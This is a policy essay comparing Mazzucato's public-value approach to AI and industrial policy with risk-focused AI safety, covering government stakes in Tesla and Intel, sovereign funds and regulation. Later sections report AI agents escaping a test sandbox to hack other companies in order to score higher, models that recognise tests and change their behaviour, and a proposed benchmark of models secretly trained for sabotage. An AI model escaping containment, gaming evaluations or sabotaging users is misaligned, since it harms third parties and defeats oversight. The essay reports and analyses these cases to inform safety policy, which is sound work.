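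Official records and company filings differ on several points. The Department of Energy lists Tesla's loan, signed in January 2010, as a direct loan. *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2015) reports that Solyndra's guarantee was for $535 million, of which the government paid out over $500 million. Tesla's shares had no stock market price in 2009. The company's annual report for 2013 shows that it went public in June 2010 at $17 a share and that its highest closing price in 2013 was $193.37.

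The government's right to buy shares also applied if Tesla succeeded. In a quarterly filing, Tesla (2011) described a warrant that let the government buy up to 3,090,111 shares at a fixed price of $7.54 each. The right would take effect in stages between December 2018 and December 2022, and the number of shares would depend on how much of the loan was still outstanding. The last repayment was due in September 2022, so if Tesla had thrived and repaid on schedule, it would still have had to sell the government cheap shares. Early repayment would reduce the number of shares, and full early repayment would reduce it to zero.

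Tesla cancelled the government's warrant by repaying its Energy Department loan early. Green Car Reports' *Tesla Will Repay Its Energy Department Loans By 2017, It Says* gave the warrant as one reason for early repayment. In May 2013, Tesla raised about $1 billion from investors and used part of it to clear the debt (Tesla, 2013). The final payment was $451.8 million, nine years ahead of schedule, and Electric Cars Report's *Tesla Motors Repays DOE Loan Nine Years Early* (2013) put the taxpayers' gain at $12 million or more. Despite that gain, Mazzucato is right that the deal was badly designed, because the better Tesla did, the more easily it could raise money and cancel the government's claim.

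If the warrant had survived and the government could have exercised it at any time, its value would have been 3,090,111 multiplied by the difference between the share price and $7.54. The table compares this value with a Solyndra loss of $500 million. That figure is slightly low, since Associated Press' *Solyndra misrepresented facts to get loan guarantee* put the likely cost at more than $500 million. The last share price comes from Tesla's *Prospectus Supplement to Prospectus dated May 1, 2019* (2020), which predates the company's share splits.

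| Date | Tesla share price | Value of the warrant | Share of Solyndra loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010, stock market listing | $17.00 | $29 million | 6% |
| April–June 2013, lowest close | $40.50 | $102 million | 20% |
| April–June 2013, highest close | $110.33 | $318 million | 64% |
| July–September 2013, highest close | $193.37 | $574 million | 115% |
| February 2020, share offering | $767.00 | $2,347 million | 469% |

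The break-even price is about $169. If the government had sold in the quarter when Tesla repaid the loan, it would have recovered less than two-thirds of the Solyndra loss. If it had waited a few more months, it could have covered the whole loss, and by 2020 it would have covered it more than four times over. At the prices in Mazzucato's book, three million shares would have been worth between $774 million and $1.4 billion in 2013, so she overstates how quickly a stake would have paid off. Her broader point still holds, at least if a government is willing to wait before selling.

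Two companies are also a poor sample, especially when one became among the most valuable in the world. A fair calculation would include every loan in the programme and what Tesla would have demanded in return for a lasting stake, such as a lower interest rate. It would also allow for the government's lower risk as a lender. The programme required applicants to be in good financial health, and nearly all of Tesla's property secured the loan. A lender with those protections normally earns less than a shareholder. Tesla estimated that the warrant was worth $6.3 million when issued, or about 1.4% of the loan, so the government had bargained for very little of the gain.

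A government stake in Solyndra would not have fixed the decision to guarantee its loan either. The inspector general's four-year investigation concluded that company officials had misrepresented facts and left out key information to get the guarantee.

### Do taxes already repay the public?

Many economists would say that the public gets its money back through taxes, jobs and better products, without owning anything. The evidence from Tesla is mixed. The Department of Energy credits its loan to Tesla with creating more than 1,500 jobs, and those workers paid taxes. But the company lost money every year from 2010 to 2013 and recorded only about $3.4 million of income tax in total over those years.

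KfW's building loans are a stronger case for relying on taxes. Mazzucato and Rodrik cite an evaluation that put the German government's return at about four euros for every euro it spent, from sales tax, social contributions and lower spending on unemployment. The government owned no part of the firms involved. The estimate may be too high, since some owners would have built or renovated anyway, but builders working in Germany mostly pay their taxes there. Mazzucato objects to relying on taxes because multinational companies avoid tax, corporate tax rates have fallen, and strong patents stop knowledge from spreading. Her objection applies better to a software company, which can more easily move its profits abroad, than to a builder.

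A windfall tax, which is an extra tax on profits above a level the law treats as normal, is meant to capture more of such profits. Suppose a company has £10 billion invested, the normal return is 10%, and the company makes a profit of £3 billion. Its excess profit is £2 billion, so a 25% windfall tax would raise £500 million. In Mazzucato's terms, this is redistribution rather than pre-distribution. It also depends on the company reporting a profit. Tesla made a net loss of $74 million in 2013, so a windfall tax would have raised nothing that year, although shareholders would have gained a great deal because the share price rose more than fivefold. The tax could also raise nothing from an AI company that spends all its revenue on research and staff.

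Unlike conditions on public money, a tax still applies to companies that refuse the money. Tesla freed itself from the government's terms as soon as private investors offered it an alternative, and large AI companies may never need to accept such terms. The budget of the UK's Sovereign AI Unit, for example, is less than 1% of what companies have pledged to invest in the country's AI.

Governments can offer AI developers some things that investors cannot. A public health service could license its patient records to a developer, with privacy safeguards, in return for royalties and a cap on prices. It is also a very large customer, so a government has considerable influence over medical AI. It has much less over a general-purpose chatbot whose maker needs neither the records nor the contract.

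### Public stakes in 2026

The Trump administration has made large public shareholdings US policy. When it ended a CHIPS Act grant to the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it demanded a 10% stake in the company. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). The administration has since announced deals with more than two dozen companies, in sectors from rare earths to energy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for the Intel stake: national security and a better return than "just giving grants away". The second is close to Mazzucato's argument about Tesla.

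Adam Kinzinger, a Republican critic of Trump, called the policy communism, and the left-wing economist Robert Reich likened it to Nazism. Wilkins and Tucker support public ownership but object that the administration arranged these deals with almost no public debate. They care most about whether the public will have a say in how a few companies use AI to change work and public discussion.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented in Washington his proposal for an AI sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that would hold assets for the public. An article on the libertarian site Reason attacked it as an unconstitutional expropriation of AI firms. That charge applies less to Mazzucato's version, in which public institutions would keep a stake in what they helped to fund. Her version would also raise less, because it would exclude companies that had taken no public money.

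A public stake on its own brings in income but gives the government little influence over a company's direction, so Mazzucato and Rodrik are right to list profit-sharing and directionality as separate conditions. Other owners can outvote a shareholder with 10%, and in Intel's case the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Dividends and share prices also depend on profit, however the company makes it. If an AI company began selling its users' attention to advertisers, a public shareholder would earn more from the kind of rent that Mazzucato wants to limit. Owning shares also creates a conflict of interest for a government that regulates the company.

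In the *Fortune* extract, Mazzucato covers the CHIPS Act at length but does not discuss the Intel stake. The deal meets her demand that taxpayers gain if the company succeeds, which the Tesla loan did not. But a shareholding does not provide the public missions or the conditions serving the public that she also wants.

The Sovereign AI Unit could ask for both shares and conditions in its contracts with British start-ups. If a foreign company bought a start-up, as Google bought DeepMind, shares would give the public part of the proceeds, but the sale would end any influence that came with them. A condition, such as a price cap for public hospitals, could bind the new owner as well. The government would have to write it to survive a sale and to prevent the company from cancelling it by repaying the money early.

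## How the approach differs from risk-focused AI safety

Mazzucato and her co-authors fear that a few companies will decide what AI is for and collect rents from everyone who depends on it. People who take a risk-focused approach fear that AI will cause severe harm, through misuse or because its developers lose control of it. Solving one problem need not solve the other. A company could charge fair prices, share its profits with the public and still release a system that helps someone build a biological weapon, while a company with very safe systems could overcharge for them.

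### Two accounts of the danger

IIPP's attitude to safety rules is clearest in its treatment of the EU AI Act. In their 2024 essay, Mazzucato and Gernone consider the Act necessary but insufficient. They expect its risk frameworks to help policymakers guard against some of AI's "most dangerous uses", and they want flexible tools for updating the rules. They do not specify which uses these are, and they never mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

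The 2022 article by Ramos and Mazzucato comes closer to risk-focused AI safety. They warn that governments which leave markets alone end up rescuing them, as in the 2008 financial crisis, and that a rescue might not be enough with AI. They add that the power of AI systems often surprises their developers. This is a reason to act before an accident, but the harms they name are bias, surveillance and concentrated ownership. Mazzucato and Valletti also urge governments to "wake up to all the ways that things can go wrong", though their 2025 article is mainly about wasted public money and dependence on foreign companies.

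Advocates of the risk-focused approach can point to an incident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported 1,224 signatories the next day.

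The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI's capabilities could outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter was too soft and doubted that ordinary security measures could contain a self-improving superintelligence.

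In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the letter and called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation but rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

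Under the law described in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Capability thresholds would also stop the training or use of models whose safety had not kept up.

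| | IIPP | Risk-focused AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Rents, inequality, surveillance, neglected public needs | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control |
| Main cause | A few companies set AI's direction | Capabilities outgrow safeguards under competitive pressure |
| Role of the state | Set goals, invest and share the gains | Check safety and limit training or release |
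| Tools | Missions, purchasing, conditions, public infrastructure | Risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, waiting periods |
| Time horizon | Years, before designs and business models settle | Months to a few years, before AI largely automates its own development |

Mazzucato and Gernone contrast their approach with "redistributive and regulatory states that act only after the fact". That description does not fit Amodei's proposals, since a regulator that can stop a training run acts before any harm occurs. Amodei also argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of its developers and the societies that govern it, which resembles Mazzucato's claim that a technology's direction is not fixed. Mazzucato and Amodei disagree mainly about which choices are most urgent.

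### Does public investment add to a race?

A government whose growth plans depend on AI has a reason to keep up with its rivals and to avoid rules that might drive investment away. Recent European policy fits this pattern. Powell and Jung (2026) trace a shift from safety towards growth in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report from IPPR, a think tank separate from the UCL institute. In 2023, the UK set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced models and then its AI Safety Institute. In 2025, it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, removed the word "Safety" from the institute's name, delayed or dropped a promised AI bill and announced a £2 billion plan for computing power.

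The EU followed a similar course. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, but the following year the European Commission launched large investment plans and then a "Digital Omnibus" that eased the Act. The rules that Mazzucato and Gernone considered necessary are therefore less secure than they assumed. Public investment may not have weakened the rules, since competition with the United States and China could have led the Commission both to invest and to ease the Act.

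The best argument for investing is that a state with no experience of building AI has to rely on companies to explain it. Ramos and Mazzucato want governments to be able to manage how AI systems are used "rather than always playing catch-up". But a government can evidently learn to judge frontier models without paying to build them. The UK gained much of its ability to test such models through the taskforce, which had a twentieth of the budget of the later computing plan and went on to become the institute.

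The effect of public investment on an AI race also depends on what the government funds. Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. A public laboratory at the frontier would face the same trade-off. Powell and Jung see merit in a "fast follower" strategy, in which a country waits to see which innovations prove valuable and then builds cheaper versions. This would add little to a race, and it fits Mazzucato's view in PubAffairs Bruxelles that Europe should put public value first instead of trying to win an AI arms race. Because a fast follower would have no frontier models of its own to study, it would still need legal access to other countries' strongest models or to the results of tests on them.

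### When the regulator owns shares

Suppose a government owns 10% of an AI company worth £500 billion, and its safety regulator finds a flaw that would take two months to fix. If the delay lowers the company's value by 4%, the government's stake loses £2 billion. Ministers would have a reason to press for quick approval, because they would see that loss immediately, while an accident prevented by the delay would never appear in any accounts.

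A government shareholder also has reasons to be strict about safety. It would bear much of the cost of a serious accident through lost tax revenue and emergency spending, and a large enough accident could make its shares worthless. Investors may not always punish caution. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. This is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen below their initial sale price the week before.

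Governments can also pressure regulators without owning shares. Powell and Jung describe how the UK government told its competition authority to emphasise investment and replaced the authority's chair with a former Amazon executive. The chair of an inquiry into cloud computing then resigned, citing the slow pace of change. These events concern competition, not safety, but they suggest that the hope of growth alone can weaken enforcement. A public stake would add a direct financial interest to that pressure. Researchers could estimate how much difference a stake makes by comparing how often inspectors penalise partly state-owned firms and private firms in the same industry.

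Powell and Jung favour sovereign AI funds that could pay dividends to citizens and support workers whom AI displaces. Such a fund should be legally separate from the safety regulator and hold shares in many companies, so that the government has no reason to favour one of them. Even then, citizens who received an AI dividend might oppose safety rules that reduced it.

### Do public missions make AI safer?

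A mission can make AI safer if it leads developers to build narrower systems. For example, a model trained only to read X-rays cannot plan a cyberattack. Powell and Jung recommend support for specialised scientific models and small models that run on local devices. A public buyer can also set a maximum error rate and refuse to pay if the system exceeds it.

Many public services will use general-purpose models made by large companies, and a mission could improve those services without making the models any safer. The UK's planning tool, for example, could meet its target for faster decisions even if its underlying model were capable of deception or hacking.

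Work that makes a model safer can still increase the total danger. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) examines how support for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, can backfire. One example is a "dangerous valley", where a system becomes safe enough for its developer to release but remains too risky for society.

Suppose releasing a system would earn £100 million, while an accident would cost the developer £600 million and society as a whole £4 billion. If the chance of an accident is 20%, the developer's expected loss is £120 million, so it does not release the system. If alignment work cuts the chance to 5%, the developer's expected loss falls to £30 million and release becomes profitable. But society's expected loss is still £200 million, twice what the release earns, and society benefits only if the chance falls below 2.5%. A safety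 mission should therefore base its target on the harm to society, because release becomes profitable for the developer at a much higher risk of accident.

Measuring progress is also difficult. Powell and Jung cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour to avoid being caught. A mission that counted only passed tests could reward models that had learned to recognise the tests.

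### Can safety wait for changes in market power?

IIPP's approach has an advantage here because it addresses commercial incentives, which risk-focused writers also recognise as a cause of the danger. Amodei accepts that these incentives can start a "race to the bottom" on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but objects to letting the AI industry police itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race. If profits push companies to take risks, safety rules alone won't remove the incentive to evade or weaken those rules.

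But changing market power takes time. The UK and the EU can already impose duties on dominant technology companies by law, and Powell and Jung complain that governments have repeatedly failed to use these powers. A programme that needs years to change the market cannot deal with a danger that Amodei expects within months. Lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI made a similar point about urgency in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling coordinated efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe.

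More competition could also make coordination harder, since more companies would have to agree. Antitrust law, which bars rivals from colluding, is already an obstacle. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, cited it as one difficulty of a joint slowdown, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination need government support for legal reasons.

Open models present a similar trade-off. Powell and Jung want governments to support open-source AI because it spreads power beyond the few companies that can afford to train frontier models. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei's statement on such models warned about cyberattacks and biological attacks but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. The danger depends on what the model can do. A small open model for translating public documents spreads power at little risk, but a developer that publishes a very capable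 model cannot take it back if someone finds a dangerous use for it.

Safety rules could increase market power. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies may want regulation because it would block new competitors. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This would spare most small firms, but a newcomer would have to comply in full as soon as it caught up.

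Governments should not wait for a more competitive market before setting safety limits, but they can prevent companies from using those limits to shield themselves from competition. A legal exemption could allow AI companies to agree on tests and waiting periods while still forbidding agreements on prices or customers. Public officials, not the companies, should set the thresholds. Mazzucato's concern about who directs AI also applies to decisions about how fast it develops.

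### Combining the two approaches

*Artificial intelligence for public value creation* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2023) is one of IPPR's two attempts to combine public goals with safety. It proposes a mission-based industrial strategy, closer supervision of AI and stronger competition policy. It divides AI's risks into misuse (such as harmful pathogens), accidents (such as powerful systems that nobody can control) and structural harms (such as rising inequality). It also counts the failure to use AI for public benefit as a harm, so a regulator would have to consider the harm from delay as well as the harm from an accident.

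Their main proposal for supervision is an Advanced AI Monitoring Hub, modelled on financial regulation. The government would identify "systemically important" AI systems by their size, capabilities, number of users and involvement in significant decisions. The hub could query data on how people use those systems, much as financial supervisors can examine detailed records of banks' mortgages. It would share its findings with other regulators and the departments responsible for industrial strategy, so the same information would serve both safety and public missions.

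The OpenAI incident shows a weakness in this design. The agents escaped during a test inside the company, so data on customers' use would not have revealed the danger beforehand. The hub would also receive reports on training and safety procedures, but the 2023 proposal does not give it Amodei's power to stop a training run.

The 2026 report calls for "AI directionism", which means steering AI towards public value as well as making it safe and expanding the industry. Powell and Jung call safety essential, but most of their detailed proposals concern adoption, competition and sharing the gains. The main exception is compulsory independent audits of high-risk AI products. They compare these audits with the UK's rule that a rising share of new cars must produce no emissions. That rule created demand for electric cars, and compulsory audits would likewise create demand for better methods of testing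 AI, which European companies could develop early.

Governments could also make safety tests a condition of public money. IPPR's *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms* (2025) found that about one in five UK AI firms receive public funds, so such a condition would not apply to most of them. It would be useful for hospital or school software, but only a law could cover the companies Amodei has in mind.

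Risk-focused AI safety has its own theory of how to direct innovation, called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Suppose a tool that lets amateurs break into hospital networks will arrive in 24 months, and a tool that repairs those networks in 30, leaving hospitals exposed for six months. Research funding that brings both tools forward by a year leaves the gap unchanged, while funding that brings only the repair tool forward by a year gives hospitals six months to prepare. Slowing down the dangerous tool would also help, so a mission to develop protective technology can be combined with measures that slow dangerous technology.

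Anthropic's voluntary rule applies this idea on a small scale. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable, but its safety and security teams can use it immediately. The distinction is harder to maintain for individual tools, because the ability to find security problems can help a company fix them or help an attacker break in. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 such problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching.

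Safety research could itself become a mission in Mazzucato's sense. A government might set the goal that independent testers should be able to detect hidden sabotage in AI models by the end of 2028. Researchers would give the testers 100 models, 50 of them secretly trained to sabotage their users. To succeed, the testers would have to identify at least 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag no more than two of the others. Some teams could examine the models' internal workings while others studied their behaviour, and funding could continue in stages as the models became harder to judge. Planted sabotage may be easier to detect than sabotage that emerges by accident, so the government should also try the winning methods on models that have misbehaved without being trained to.
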